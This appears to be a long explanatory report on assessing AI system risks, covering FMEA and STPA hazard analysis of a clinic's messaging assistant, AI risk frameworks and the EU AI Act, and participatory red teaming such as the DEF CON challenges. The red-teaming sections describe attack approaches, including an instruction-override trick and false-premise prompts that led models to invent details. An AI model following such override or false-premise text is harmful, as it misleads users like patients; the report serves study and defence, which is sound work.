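A deeper limitation of FMEA is that it looks for things that fail. *A new approach to software safety using STPA* (Thomas, 2017) describes an accident in which an Airbus A320's software followed its rules but blocked the thrust reversers, which help to stop the aircraft, after touchdown. To prevent the reversers from opening in the air, the software counted the aircraft as landed only if there were 6.3 tons on each main landing-gear strut and the wheels were turning at 72 knots or more. In this landing, the software took nine seconds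 to release the reversers, and the pilots could not override it. The aircraft ran off the runway and caught fire.

Pan and colleagues give an AI example. A maintenance assistant retrieves a procedure that is out of date, a language model presents it as current, and a technician follows it. The technician does the wrong thing even though no single component seems to have failed. Pan and colleagues propose extending FMEA to cover such cases, by looking for failures at four levels:

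- the technical components;
- the loop in which an agent acts, checks and stops;
- the agent's conduct, such as exceeding its authority;
- the network of agents and the organisation that governs them.

That would help a team think beyond the model, but it still has to imagine the failure before it can write it down.

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, developed STPA for accidents of this kind. *STPA Primer* (Leveson, 2013) explains that older methods are based on reliability theory, which deals with how often parts fail, whereas STPA is based on systems theory. STPA treats safety as a control problem. Somebody or something has to keep the system out of dangerous states, and the analyst looks for ways that this control could be inadequate.

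### One approval, taken through the four steps

**Losses and hazards.** The analyst first identifies losses, which are outcomes the stakeholders refuse to accept, and then hazards, which are states of the system that could lead to those losses. One loss at the clinic is that a patient comes to serious harm because treatment was late. A hazard that could lead to this loss is that a patient believes the clinic has dealt with an urgent problem when no clinician has seen it. If the problem turns out to be minor, the patient avoids harm only by luck.

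The analyst then draws the **control structure**, a diagram of who directs whom and what information comes back. A controller is a person, team or program that gives directions, called control actions. It uses the information it gets back, called feedback, to form a picture of whatever it controls.

| Controller | Control action | What it directs | Feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice manager | Sets the hourly target | The nurse | The number of messages cleared |
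| Nurse | Approves, edits or rejects drafts | The assistant | Each draft, with the message it answers |
| Assistant | Sends replies and changes bookings | The patient's care | New messages from the patient |

Two gaps are already visible. The manager learns how many messages the nurse cleared but not how many went wrong, and the nurse learns nothing about what has happened since the patient sent the original message.

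**Unsafe control actions.** Next, the analyst takes each control action and asks how it could create a hazard. There are only four possibilities to check, which Mylius (2025), in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, lists as not providing the action, providing it when it causes a hazard, getting the timing or order wrong, and getting the duration wrong. For the nurse's approval, they might be:

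| Type | The nurse's approval |
|---|---|
| Not given | The shift ends before the nurse approves a reply telling a patient to go to hospital |
| Wrongly given | The nurse approves a reply that contains another patient's results |
| Mistimed | The nurse approves a reply after the patient has written again with worse news |
| Wrong duration | A standing approval to answer a carer stays in force after the patient withdraws permission |

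The third row is easy to miss when people discuss what might break, because the reply is correct and the nurse is right to approve it on the available evidence.

**Loss scenarios.** Finally, the analyst works out how each unsafe action could happen. At 9:00 a patient asks to move Thursday's blood test. The assistant finds a place on Monday and drafts a reply that ends "There is nothing else you need to do". At 10:30 the same patient writes to say they have fainted twice. The assistant marks this message as urgent and adds it to the duty doctor's list, which the doctor reads at noon. At 11:00 the nurse checks the draft against the first message, finds it correct and approves it. The patient, who reported fainting half an hour earlier, reads that there is nothing else they need to do and decides not to call an ambulance.

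Every component worked as specified. The assistant sorted both messages correctly, the screen showed the draft beside the message it answered, and the nurse read carefully. The weakness is missing feedback, because the screen does not show that the patient has written again. An FMEA could have caught this if someone had thought of "reply arrives after a second message" as a failure mode, but the method would not have prompted them to.

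Falzone and Treynor Sloss (2024), in *The Evolution of SRE at Google*, give four places to look for the causes of an unsafe action. Applied to the ill-timed reply, they suggest different repairs:

- The controller behaves wrongly. The nurse sees the second message but approves anyway, perhaps from approval fatigue.
- The feedback is wrong or missing. The screen hides the second message.
- The action never arrives. The nurse withdraws the draft in time, but the software doesn't receive the instruction.
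- The controlled process behaves wrongly. The sending tool holds an approved reply for an hour, and the patient writes again in the meantime.

Each scenario leads to a testable requirement. For the hidden message, the software might be required to hold any draft if the patient has written again since their original request. A tester can check this by sending two messages from a fictional patient 90 minutes apart.

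### From a requirement to a rule

A written requirement has no effect until somebody builds it into the system. Doshi and colleagues show how this might work for a calendar agent that resolves clashes between appointments. In their example, a user books treatment for a sexually transmitted disease at the same time as a work meeting. The agent offers to move the meeting, the user agrees, and the agent emails the user's coworkers and reveals the reason. There is no attacker, and the user approved the move without knowing what the email would contain.

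In one version of STPA, the analyst first identifies what each stakeholder values. Violating one of these values counts as a loss. For example, if a stakeholder values privacy, a leak of private information is a loss. The analyst then writes requirements and converts them into rules that separate software enforces before any tool runs. Some rules block an action, some require one, and some allow one without asking the user. The rest prompt the user, but only when the decision could lead to a real loss.

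Doshi and colleagues tested the idea on a formal model of the system, using software that tries every sequence of steps up to a set length. The software quickly found sequences that leaked private data when the rules were absent, but found none when they were applied, and the agent could still reschedule meetings. This is a stronger guarantee than a filter that usually works can give, but it covers only the formal model. The rules also depend on correct labels for private information, and Doshi and colleagues had not yet built the policy engine for a real agent.

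### Google's experience

The best-known trial of STPA on software took place at Google. According to Mylius, two engineers working part-time for five months found defects behind at least four major incidents. That is a good result for less than one engineer-year of work. The engineers claimed that doing the analysis at the outset "would likely have prevented" the incidents, but they made that judgement afterwards, when it is easier to see which defects mattered. The pilot also concerned the reliability of Google's services rather than AI, and no second pair of engineers used another method for comparison.

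Falzone and Treynor Sloss, who both worked on reliability at Google, describe a 2021 outage that shows what the method is used to find. A program monitored how much computing capacity each internal service used, and reduced the allowance of any service that consistently used less than its share. It received a figure far below a critical service's actual usage, and calculated a new allowance to match. The software delayed the reduction for several weeks so that someone could intervene, but it did not notify anyone of the pending change. When the reduction took effect, the service failed.

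The program worked as its designers intended with the figure it had, and the delay was a sound safety measure that nobody knew to use. Google's engineers had put much more care into the calculation than into the information it used. Falzone and Treynor Sloss say feedback is often the less well understood half of a system. The clinic's approval screen has the same kind of flaw.

Google has since analysed some of its most complex systems. Falzone and Treynor Sloss report that each analysis took engineer-weeks and that together the analyses found hundreds of scenarios that engineers could address before they caused an outage. They do not say how many of those scenarios would have happened, and probably no one could know. Both also advocate the method. The evidence suggests that STPA is practical for a large software company, but it doesn't establish that STPA finds more than another kind of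 competent review would.

### Both methods on machine-learning systems

Rismani and colleagues' 2023 study comes closer to a comparison. They applied FMEA and STPA to a product that generates images from text, at three stages: preparing the training data, combining the model with its safety filters, and use by a film-maker. They drew on workshops with 15 artists and interviews with eight people who develop, evaluate or manage such systems.

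| Stage | Failure modes (FMEA) | Unsafe control actions (STPA) |
|---|---|---|
| Preparing the data | 22 | 22 |
| Combining the models | 14 | 16 |
| Use by an artist | 11 | 9 |

The two methods' totals are identical, at 47 each. Both revealed that a filter meant to remove foreign languages could also remove new English words. Such words often come from marginalised groups, so the product might serve artists from those groups badly. Only STPA revealed faults in communication between teams, such as ethics and safety staff sending their filtering requirements to the product team too late. An audit of the model would not reveal this delay, nor would a list of data-processing steps, because sending the requirements is not one of those steps.

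The lead author carried out all six analyses, with comments from colleagues, so what she learned from one method may have helped with the other. None of the team had ten years' experience in safety engineering, and they describe the lists as illustrations rather than complete analyses. Nobody checked whether the predicted failures occurred. The difference in kind between the two methods' findings therefore deserves the most weight, because it follows from how the methods work.

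*From Silos to Systems* (Rismani, Dobbe and Moon, 2024) applies STPA to three AI systems, including one that warns doctors of sepsis in premature babies. The warning model could pass an audit of its accuracy and fairness and still contribute to a death, if a doctor trusts a wrong alert or misunderstands a correct one. Whether the doctor controls the system also depends on the hospital's rules. If doctors may ignore the alert, it is advice, but if they must act on it, the software is effectively directing them. At the clinic, a target that counts every rejected draft against the nurse would shift control from the nurse to the assistant in the same way.

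### Failures between a person and a machine

Neither FMEA nor STPA includes a list of the ways people and AI systems misunderstand each other. *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy* (Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn, 2025) provides one. The analyst draws the person's and the machine's activities side by side and marks each point where one passes something to the other. At each point, the analyst applies a general list of failures, adapted to the task, and traces the causes and effects of each failure.

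The first part of the list compares the user's intent with the designer's, under the headings of use, misuse, abuse and disuse. A nurse who treats the label "routine" as a diagnosis is misusing the assistant, and a receptionist who looks up a neighbour's records with it is abusing it. Disuse would be a nurse ignoring the labels altogether. The second part asks six questions about the machine's output.

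| Question | A failure at the clinic |
|---|---|
| Accuracy: how often is the output acceptable? | The assistant misfiles one message in 50 |
| Bias: do the bad outputs follow a pattern? | Most of the misfiled messages come from people writing in a second language |
| Variability: does the same input give the same output? | The same message is urgent on one attempt and routine on the next |
| Stability: does a small change in the input matter too much? | A spelling mistake turns an urgent message into a routine one |
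| Uncertainty: does the system handle and report its confidence properly? | A guess looks exactly like a confident answer on the screen |
| Robustness: does it cope near the edge of its intended use? | It files a long letter from a foreign hospital as routine |

Larwood and colleagues use the example of an invented AI assistant for air traffic controllers. They based it partly on a real incident in December 2023, when a busy controller missed a chance to land an aircraft sooner after its crew had declared a fuel emergency. In the example, the assistant recommends a new landing order that the controller cannot understand in the time available. The controller might follow it without understanding it, or might ignore it and, after a few such experiences, ignore every recommendation. The same fault in the assistant can therefore lead to opposite mistakes by the controller, and a remedy for one,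 such as urging controllers to trust the assistant, could make the other worse.

The questions are a useful prompt for an FMEA or for the last step of an STPA. But Larwood and colleagues have not reported a trial with a real team, so there is no evidence yet that analysts who use the questions find more than those who don't.

### Objections and replies

**The results of both methods depend on the analyst.** Rismani and colleagues found in 2023 that the choice of scope could change the results drastically, and the hospital teams' missing doses show that knowing the work is not enough. Mylius replies that people can learn STPA because it is systematic, and that someone who already works in system safety can do so within a few weeks. But Holthaus reports in *Teaching a new way to prevent outages at Google* that a two-day workshop was too short to teach people to draw a useful control structure.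 Only about half the people who registered for a later three-day course attended, and most attendees did not go on to analyse their own systems.

A better reply is that the method leaves a record that others can criticise. If the clinic's control structure has no arrow from patients back to the manager, a receptionist can point this out without training in STPA. Rismani, Dobbe and Moon suggest that several analysts with different backgrounds work separately and then compare their lists. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) supplies prompts about AI for each part of a control loop, which should help analysts who know safety engineering better than they know AI.

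Language models could do some of the work, but they introduce new problems. A review, *AI- and Ontology-Based Enhancements to FMEA for Advanced Systems Engineering* (2025), finds that they speed up the drafting of an FMEA but rate failures inconsistently, so people still have to check the results. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applies STPA to an AI tool that performs STPA. The hazards include a tampered system description that steers the analysis, and a report that is emailed before anyone has resolved its errors.

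In 2023, Rismani and colleagues spent 10 to 12 hours sketching each analysis, in addition to the workshops and interviews. A small clinic could not repeat that for every tool it buys, but the supplier could analyse the product once and leave each clinic to add its own staffing and targets. Mylius points out that a team can also start with one loss it particularly fears and follow only the unsafe actions that lead to it. Slides from SREcon (2025), a conference for reliability engineers, include the familiar argument that most defects enter during design but are found in testing or in use, when they cost more to fix. This supports early analysis in general but does not show that STPA is the cheapest form of it.

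**STPA doesn't estimate how likely each scenario is.** *RL-STPA* (2026) describes it as a worst-case method. Mylius argues that numbers can be misleading where data are scarce and the harm could be severe. Falzone and Treynor Sloss argue that for some losses, such as breaches of privacy, the acceptable number is zero, so their rarity matters less. Both arguments are reasonable, and the problems with FMEA's scores show that a flawed score can be worse than no score.

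A clinic with 40 unsafe control actions and enough money to fix five could rank them by the severity of the loss and the ease of the repair. Where the cause is accidental and the clinic keeps good records, it could also use measured frequencies. Holding a drafted reply when the patient has sent another message is probably cheap and protects against a severe loss, so it would rank near the top even without an estimate of how often patients faint.

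The clinic's supplier may replace the language model after the analysis. Pan and colleagues write that evidence about reliability expires when the model, the documents it draws on or its tools change. Rismani, Dobbe and Moon found that retraining, updates and wider use were a recurring source of loss scenarios in their AI cases. Conventional STPA does not usually consider these changes because it assumes a system with fixed capabilities.

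Changes to the system affect an FMEA more than an STPA. A new model could make every occurrence rating in an FMEA wrong at once. Much of an STPA would still hold, because the nurse, the screen and the hourly target would be the same, and the screen would still hide the second message however good the new model was. The control structure also shows which actions a change affects, so the team doesn't have to start again. But the clinic has to know that something has changed, so its contract should require the supplier to give notice of a new model, a new tool or new standing instructions. The practice manager should also treat a new target for the nurses as a change to the system.

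## Risk-management standards and impact assessments

An FMEA or STPA produces a list of weaknesses, but somebody still has to act on it after the workshop ends. An organisation-wide risk framework gives that job to named people. It adds four things to a single analysis:

- an owner for each risk, with the authority to do something about it;
- a risk register, which is a running list of risks with the owner, planned measures and next check for each;
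- criteria for acceptable risk, ideally set before anyone has seen the test results;
- monitoring after release, so that a change in the system or its use reopens the entry.

None of these finds a weakness by itself, because the entries have to come from other work, such as interviews, a threat model or a hazard analysis. But a register can stop a finding from getting lost between the nurse who heard about it and the engineer who could fix it.

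### One worry, from consultation to check

Suppose the clinic invites patients to an evening meeting about the assistant, and one of them asks, "My cousin works on reception. Can she see what I write?" The practice manager doesn't know, and asks the supplier which accounts can open messages. It turns out that receptionists have the same kind of account as nurses, so they can read everything. The supplier's support engineers can also read messages, through the log. The manager writes this entry:

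| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Raised by | A patient, at the consultation evening |
| Weakness | Receptionists and the supplier's engineers can read every message |
| Possible harm | Someone the patient knows learns about their health, or worried patients leave out symptoms |
| Owner | Practice manager |
| Measures | Give receptionists accounts that show only bookings; remove message text from the engineers' view of the log; state on the message form who reads messages |
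| Acceptable if | No receptionist or engineer can open a message, and fewer than one patient in ten is wrong about who reads them |
| Check | Every month and after each software update, try to open a test message from each kind of account. Twice a year, ask 30 patients who reads their messages |

The number 30 comes from the same formula as in user testing. If a tenth of patients misunderstood the notice, the chance that 30 randomly chosen patients would all answer correctly would be 0.9^30, or about 4%. Thirty correct answers would therefore be fairly good evidence that the notice works.

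The manager could instead have written "Privacy: medium risk, covered by the privacy policy" and closed the entry the same day. The register would have looked complete, but the cousin would still have been able to read the messages. The longer entry is better because somebody compared the patient's worry with the actual permissions, and because it includes a check that the clinic could fail.

The entry also depends on two organisations. The manager can ask for different reception accounts, but only the supplier can change what its engineers see. The clinic therefore needs a named person at the supplier and an agreed date. Otherwise, the person responsible for half of the weakness will be unable to fix it.

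### What the frameworks require

Four frameworks cover this kind of work, and they differ in who has to act and whether they are binding.

| Framework | Who it is for | Binding? | Consulting users or affected people |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST AI Risk Management Framework | Any organisation | No | Recommended |
| ISO/IEC 42005 | Any organisation that develops or uses AI | No, unless a contract requires it | A matter for guidance, not a duty |
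| EU AI Act, Article 9 | Suppliers of high-risk systems | Yes, from December 2027 or August 2028 | No duty |
| EU AI Act, Article 27 | Public bodies, private providers of public services, and some lenders and insurers | Yes, from December 2027 | No duty, but an explanatory note suggests it |

NIST published its framework in January 2023. In Muhammad, Yow and colleagues (2025), in *CORTEX*, the framework appears as a flexible, non-binding one for any sector. It has four functions:

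- **Govern:** set policies and responsibilities. The clinic decides that the practice manager owns privacy risks and has a budget for fixing them.
- **Map:** describe the setting, the intended use and the people affected. This is where the consultation evening belongs.
- **Measure:** test and track the risks that mapping found, for example by trying to open messages from a reception account.
- **Manage:** decide which risks to treat first, act on them and keep watching after release. The clinic might also decide not to use the assistant at all.

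Governing continues throughout the other three functions. The framework recommends collecting feedback from people outside the development team and giving affected communities a way to report problems. But it lets an organisation's own risk tolerance determine how much consultation its assessments need, so an organisation that tolerates more risk can consult fewer people and still follow the framework.

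ISO/IEC 42005, an international standard published in 2025, is narrower and gives guidance on assessing how a single AI system could affect individuals, groups and society. The organisation decides when an assessment is necessary, who carries it out and who approves it. It then documents the system, its data and setting, the people affected, the likely benefits and harms, and the measures planned in response. The clinic could use the standard to structure its assessment, but the standard does not require it to speak to any patients. A related standard, ISO/IEC 42001, sets requirements for managing AI across an organisation, including impact assessments, and organisations can be certified against it.

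### The EU's two duties

The EU AI Act places its main duties on "high-risk" systems. Annex III lists sensitive uses, such as recruitment, credit scoring and the triage of emergency patients. Annex I covers AI in regulated products, such as medical devices. An assistant that only books appointments is probably not high-risk, but one that sorts messages by urgency might be, either as emergency triage or as a medical device. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, excludes AI used solely for convenience or efficiency from the definition of a safety component. The exclusion does not apply if the AI's failure would endanger health, as misfiling a message about chest pain could.

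Article 9 would apply to the clinic's supplier. The current text, on the European Commission's *Article 9* page, requires the supplier to manage risks continuously throughout the system's life. The supplier must identify known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, consider foreseeable misuse, and use data gathered after release. It must remove risks through design where technically feasible, control those it cannot remove, and give information and, where appropriate, training to the organisations that use the system. It must also test the system against measures and thresholds set in advance.

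The remaining risk must be "judged to be acceptable", but Article 9 does not define "acceptable" or specify who makes that judgement. The supplier must consider effects on children and other vulnerable groups but does not have to consult them. The duty also covers only risks that the supplier can reasonably reduce through design, development or technical information. A supplier could restrict the receptionists' accounts, but it has little control over a manager's hourly target, so this weakness could easily fall outside its risk process.

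Article 27 would apply to the clinic itself, if the assistant falls under Annex III. Before first using the system, the clinic would have to carry out a fundamental-rights impact assessment. According to the European Commission's *Article 27* page, the assessment describes:

- the work in which the clinic will use the system;
- how long and how often it will use it;
- which groups of people the system is likely to affect;
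- the specific harms they could suffer;
- how people will supervise the system;
- what the clinic will do if harm occurs, including how it will handle complaints.

The clinic must send the results to the regulator and update the assessment when something relevant changes. A private clinic could also have this duty if it provides a public service, and the European Commission's *Recital 96* page lists healthcare as an example. But Article 27 does not cover systems that are high-risk only because they are regulated products. If the assistant counted as a medical device but not as emergency triage, the supplier would have to manage its risks, but the clinic would not have to carry out a fundamental-rights assessment.

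Recital 96 also suggests that organisations "could involve relevant stakeholders", including representatives of affected groups, where appropriate, but recitals explain a law and do not create duties of their own. The EU's general data-protection law already applies and goes further. It requires organisations to assess the impact of high-risk uses of personal data and, where appropriate, to seek the views of the people concerned or their representatives. Since the July amendment, an organisation can include relevant parts of that assessment in its Article 27 assessment. The clinic can therefore reuse patients' answers about who they thought read their messages, but if it never asked them, reusing the earlier assessment will not supply that information.

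### The postponement

As of December 2026, neither Article 9 nor Article 27 applies yet. Both were due to apply to Annex III systems from 2 August 2026, but the amendment postponed this to 2 December 2027. Article 9 will apply to AI in Annex I products from 2 August 2028, a year later than planned.

The EU's stated reasons were late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities. The standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) timeline, updated in October 2026. By then the bodies had published one harmonised standard, on quality management for AI suppliers, and the others were still in development. A supplier that follows a harmonised standard is legally presumed to meet the corresponding duties, so many suppliers had good reason to want the standards before the duties applied.

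Civil-society groups objected to the delay. *AI Omnibus*, from the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL), warns that suppliers may rush non-compliant systems to market before the new date. The law gives them an incentive to do so, because systems already in use by then become subject to the new duties only if their design changes significantly, and one unit sold before the date can exempt later units of the same model. Suppliers and users of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. An assistant that a private clinic buys in November 2027 could remain outside the rules for years. Replacing its language model might count as a significant change, which gives the clinic another reason to insist that the supplier announce any replacement.

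### Whether frameworks find weaknesses

A framework can require an organisation to identify its risks without showing it how. The many catalogues of AI risks range from top-ten lists to collections of thousands. *Developing a Risk Identification Framework for Foundation Model Uses* (Piorkowski, Richards and colleagues, 2025) argues that neither these catalogues nor benchmarks show which risks matter for a particular use. Occasional errors in a model's summaries, for example, may be harmless for film reviews but dangerous for legal contracts.

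From earlier research, they derive four requirements for a better method:

- Look for risks in every part of the system, including its use, context, data, model and prompts.
- Let the use determine which risks matter.
- Link each risk to the part that causes it and the stage of development at which somebody can assess it.
- Make the method understandable to people who know little about AI risks.

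The third requirement would help the clinic because no single organisation has all the information. The AI developer knows how it trained the model and the supplier knows the model's standing instructions, but only the clinic could learn about the cousin on reception. Separating the parts also lets the clinic reuse any assessment of the model that the supplier has already done for another customer, and concentrate on its own patients and staff.

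The parts can lead to opposite conclusions, though. Piorkowski and colleagues write that prompt attacks matter less when an organisation uses a model internally under suitable controls, and that misuse matters more when the prompt includes text from users. Both descriptions fit the clinic's assistant, and it would be a serious mistake to consider only the first, because the clinic's own nurses operate the assistant but strangers write the messages.

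Their paper gives an illustrative example rather than a field trial, so it does not show whether practitioners would find more weaknesses this way. The method also selects from known risks. It would probably lead the clinic to consider "disclosure of personal information", but somebody would still have to ask patients who they worried might see their information.

CORTEX addresses a different complaint, that frameworks and impact assessments describe risks without scoring them. Muhammad and colleagues sorted more than 1,200 recorded AI incidents into 29 groups of technical vulnerabilities. Their score combines likelihood and impact, with adjustments for factors such as context and governance. The score might help a large organisation sort a long risk register, but groups based on recorded incidents are likely to miss harms that nobody reported. A composite score can also hide poor ratings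 on individual factors, as FMEA's can.

The closest evidence on how organisations assess risks in practice comes from the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA), which conducted 38 interviews with suppliers, users and experts in five countries, according to Agence Europe's *European Union Agency for Fundamental Rights calls for better assessment of impact*. FRA's *Assessing high-risk artificial intelligence* (2025) concludes that many people who develop, sell and use high-risk AI do not know how to assess or reduce risks to fundamental rights systematically, and have little awareness of the different rights a system could affect.

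This gives little reason to expect self-assessments to find unfamiliar weaknesses. But the fieldwork took place in 2024, before the duties applied, and covered asylum, education, employment, law enforcement and public benefits but not healthcare. Interviews also cannot show what a completed assessment missed. A better study would compare completed assessments with the problems that later emerged, as Shebl and colleagues did with FMEA and hospital incident reports. There seems to be no such study of AI impact assessments, so it is still unknown whether they mostly find new weaknesses or mostly document known ones.

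The clinic can collect some evidence of its own from the "raised by" field in its register. After a year, the manager could count how many entries came from patients and staff and how many from the supplier's list. The manager should also look for complaints about problems missing from the register. If every entry was copied from the supplier's list, the consultation probably found nothing or nobody wrote down what patients said.

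### Box-ticking and the value of records

Critics fear that organisations will do just enough paperwork to comply. *Assessing Fundamental Rights Risks in High-Risk AI Systems* (Riehle, 2026) reports this concern in a summary of the FRA study, along with gaps in assessors' knowledge. *Co-Producing AI* (Mushkani, Berard and colleagues, 2025) objects that the NIST framework and the AI Act remain largely aspirational and leave responsibility with experts and organisations instead of the affected public. It adds that most participation is brief or limited to one phase of a project.

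They propose that citizens, specialists and developers define the problem together and write the first risk register before design begins. At the clinic, a patient could then have asked about the cousin before the supplier decided what each account could access. The proposal draws on four workshops in Montréal with 20 researchers, industry practitioners and civil-society advocates. The participants know the field well, but they are not a sample of the affected public either. One said that monthly meetings are sustainable only if the budget covers "childcare and travel for community members", a practical point that a clinic could easily overlook.

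Consulting people more often helps only if the organisation can use what they say. Schwartz and colleagues write that many organisations lack the skills to turn user reviews and complaints into changes to a product. Such an organisation could hold regular consultation meetings and still produce an assessment as vague as "Privacy: medium risk".

Written records make neglect visible, which is the best reply to the charge of box-ticking. Under the AI Act's explanation of Article 9, reproduced on DATUREX's *Recital 65* page, suppliers should justify and document significant decisions. If the clinic's register shows three missed checks beside the practice manager's name, the manager cannot claim that nobody raised the problem. Without a register, the person who answered the patient's question might be the only one who remembers it.

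That reply works only if somebody reads the records. The regulator will receive the results of the clinic's assessment under Article 27, and the amended Act lets public bodies that protect fundamental rights request documents from the regulator when their work requires it. Neither provision entitles the patient to see the clinic's register. The records also can't show that a worry was neglected if nobody wrote it down.

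The clinic could go beyond the legal minimum by telling the patient what it found and what it changed. This would take a few minutes, and it would give someone outside the clinic a reason to complain if receptionists regained access.

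## Red teaming with the public and with affected groups

Participatory red teaming invites members of the public, or the people a failure would hurt, to try to make an AI system fail. Companies usually give this work to their own staff or to hired specialists. In a participatory session, a clinic's patients can try to make its AI assistant fail in the ways that worry them, rather than only describing those worries at a consultation evening.

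Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues (2025), in *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You*, list common complaints about in-house teams: they may know too much about the system to test it fairly, they tend to use the developer's categories of harm instead of the users', and their members are often too alike. Several of these writers organise public exercises, so they have an interest in the argument, but the complaints are plausible. For example, the supplier's engineers have probably never had to hide an appointment from a partner, so they might not think to test for that risk.

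### How to run a session

Suppose the clinic invites a dozen people to test the assistant one Saturday. The session has seven steps:

1. Choose the system and the harms. The supplier sets up a copy of the whole assistant, with fictional patients and the same settings as the live version. The clinic picks two harms: revealing an appointment to the wrong person, and reassuring someone who needs urgent care.
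2. Recruit. The clinic invites patients, carers, a receptionist and a domestic-abuse adviser, and pays them for their time.
3. Brief. An organiser explains what the assistant should do, what counts as a failure and what is off limits, such as typing in real people's details. Anyone can stop early and still receive full pay.
4. Set tasks. Each person gets a role and a goal, such as playing a patient's partner and finding out when the next appointment is. Some time is left for people to try their own ideas.
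5. Record every attempt, including those that fail. The software keeps the whole conversation, and the tester adds what they were trying to do and whether they think it worked.
6. Judge. Two people who did not make the attempt rate it separately and give reasons. A third person settles any large disagreement.
7. Report. The organisers describe each failure, how often it happened, who was testing and what instructions they had.

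The instructions belong in the report because they limit what testers can find. In *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) reviewed 228 red-teaming exercises and methods. Some instructions invited testers to cause any harm they could, while others named a single risk. The time allowed ranged from thirty minutes to two weeks. The researchers then gave AI attackers different versions of the same instructions. Changing the area of harm altered the odds of success almost as much as changing the model under attack. Attacks succeeded more often when the instructions included worked examples and less often when they included definitions of harm.

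People may respond differently from those simulated attackers. But however the clinic's testers respond, a session about leaked appointments will provide almost no evidence about bad medical advice.

Organisers can test a wider range of situations by varying the tasks systematically. *STAR* (Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, 2024), a Google DeepMind study, gave each tester a random combination of a rule to break, a level of persistence and a kind of use. For some rules, it also named a demographic group to target. The clinic could combine three roles (patient, carer and partner), four tasks and two languages, for 24 combinations. If 12 people make six attempts each, every combination gets three attempts. Three attempts give a 66% chance of seeing a failure that happens 30% of the time in that combination, but only a 3% chance of seeing one that happens 1% of the time.

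### The 2023 challenge at DEF CON

The best-known public exercise took place in August 2023 at DEF CON, a hacker convention in Las Vegas. In *Red-Teaming Large Language Models to Identify Novel AI Risks*, written for the White House, Mislove (2023) called it the first public assessment of its kind. Participants tested models from Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Hugging Face, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Stability AI, according to Business Wire's *More Than 2,200 Participants Exchange More Than 165,000 Messages*.

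*Defcon Contest Highlights AI Security* reports that contestants had 50 minutes and a choice of 21 challenges. The organisers' slides, *Generative Red Team Challenge*, record 2,244 participants and 17,469 conversations over two and a half days. Contestants submitted a conversation for grading when they believed they had completed a challenge. Graders accepted 2,702 of the 6,384 submissions, or 42%, although the slides give 45%. The three highest scorers each won a graphics card worth $4,500.

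The table combines the organisers' count of conversations with the success rates for submitted attempts reported in ITPro Today's *Hackers competed to uncover AI chatbots' weaknesses. Here's what they found*.

| Challenge: get the model to... | Conversations | Submissions accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Make a mathematical error | 1,668 | 76% |
| Describe an invented place as real | 1,069 | 61% |
| Invent or misstate a US law | 435 | 45% |
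| Treat majority and minority groups inconsistently | 191 | 40% |
| Call one group of people less valuable than others | 773 | 24% |
| Excuse human rights violations | 529 | 20% |

These percentages are not the models' failure rates, because contestants submitted only the conversations they thought had worked. The 76% for mathematics means that graders usually agreed the answer was wrong, which is easy to check. The 20% for human rights is probably lower because the models resisted better, but also because graders disagreed about what counts as excusing an abuse.

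Another grading rule had a similar effect. In five challenges about false information, graders had to be able to check the facts on Wikipedia. This was a sensible way to avoid long arguments, but a false statement about a local clinic's opening hours would have earned nothing.

The failures that were easiest to cause took little technical skill. The well-known trick of telling a model to disregard its earlier instructions failed in all 580 tries. Questions that contained a false assumption worked much better, because the models often accepted the assumption and added more false details. The organisers' summary, reprinted in OODA Loop's *Findings from the DEFCON31 AI Village Inaugural Generative AI Red Team Challenge* (2024), warns that ordinary users can do this by accident. A patient who writes confidently that a doctor told them to stop a medicine could get a reply that treats this as true.

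Readers cannot use the results to rank the eight companies, because some supplied research models with little safety training, others supplied complete systems with extra filters, and the published conversations did not identify the company. Some of the people who wrote the report worked for Google or Cohere, two of the eight companies, though they described their analysis as independent. The models are now more than three years old, so the success rates are mainly of historical interest.

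### What a self-selected crowd misses

People who enter a contest at a hacker convention are not typical users. The organisers knew this, so one of them flew in 220 students from 18 states. Contestants still held 2,350 conversations about extracting a hidden credit card number and only 275 about false information on citizens' rights.

Weidinger and colleagues compared a sample of the DEF CON conversations with conversations that real users of an AI system had flagged as bad. About 30% of the flagged conversations were about advice and recommendations, compared with 0.4% of those from DEF CON. The organisers' choice of challenges explains some of this gap, so a more typical crowd would not have fully closed it. Even in Google DeepMind's own exercise, which recruited testers from a range of demographic groups, only 1.3% of conversations were about advice and recommendations.

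Organisers have tried recruiting more widely. In autumn 2024, NIST and the non-profit Humane Intelligence opened an online exercise to any adult living in the United States, and 457 people enrolled. Participants tried to make a meal planner give harmful advice, a travel adviser make mistakes and a film guide reveal spoilers. Kennedy and colleagues also describe an exercise in Singapore that tested for bias across nine countries and languages. But open enrolment still attracts volunteers with time and interest. The organisers of the US exercise then chose the team for their next event from the 30 highest scorers, which favours people who are good at contests.

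But a red team can be useful without being representative. If one tester gets the clinic assistant to reveal an appointment, the weakness exists, however unusual the tester is. Schwartz and colleagues therefore separate red teaming, which identifies failures, from field testing, which measures how common they are in regular use. Who the testers are matters most when they don't find a problem. A poster in the waiting room would mostly recruit confident patients who read well, and if they report no confusing replies, the clinic should not conclude that other patients would find the replies clear.

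### Why the 2024 event asked for stronger evidence

The 2024 event at DEF CON tested one model, OLMo, from the non-profit Allen Institute for AI. AI Village's *Announcing Generative Red Team 2 at DEF CON 32* explains that the 2023 contest had collected single examples of bad behaviour, whereas the organisers now wanted proper evaluations. Participants had to show that OLMo did not match the claims in its model card, a document describing what a model should do and where it falls short.

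The change was made because a language model can give different answers to the same question, so one bad answer may reveal nothing new. *How I Won DEF CON's Generative AI Red-Teaming Challenge*, by a researcher at CSET, a Georgetown University think tank, gives the example of a card stating that the model refuses at least 95% of toxic questions about minority groups. Even if the true rate is exactly 95%, someone who asks 20 such questions has a 64% chance (1 − 0.95^20) of getting at least one bad answer. Among 200 questions, about 10 bad answers would be normal. Twenty or more would happen by chance less than 1% of the time, which would be good evidence that the claim is wrong for that kind of question.

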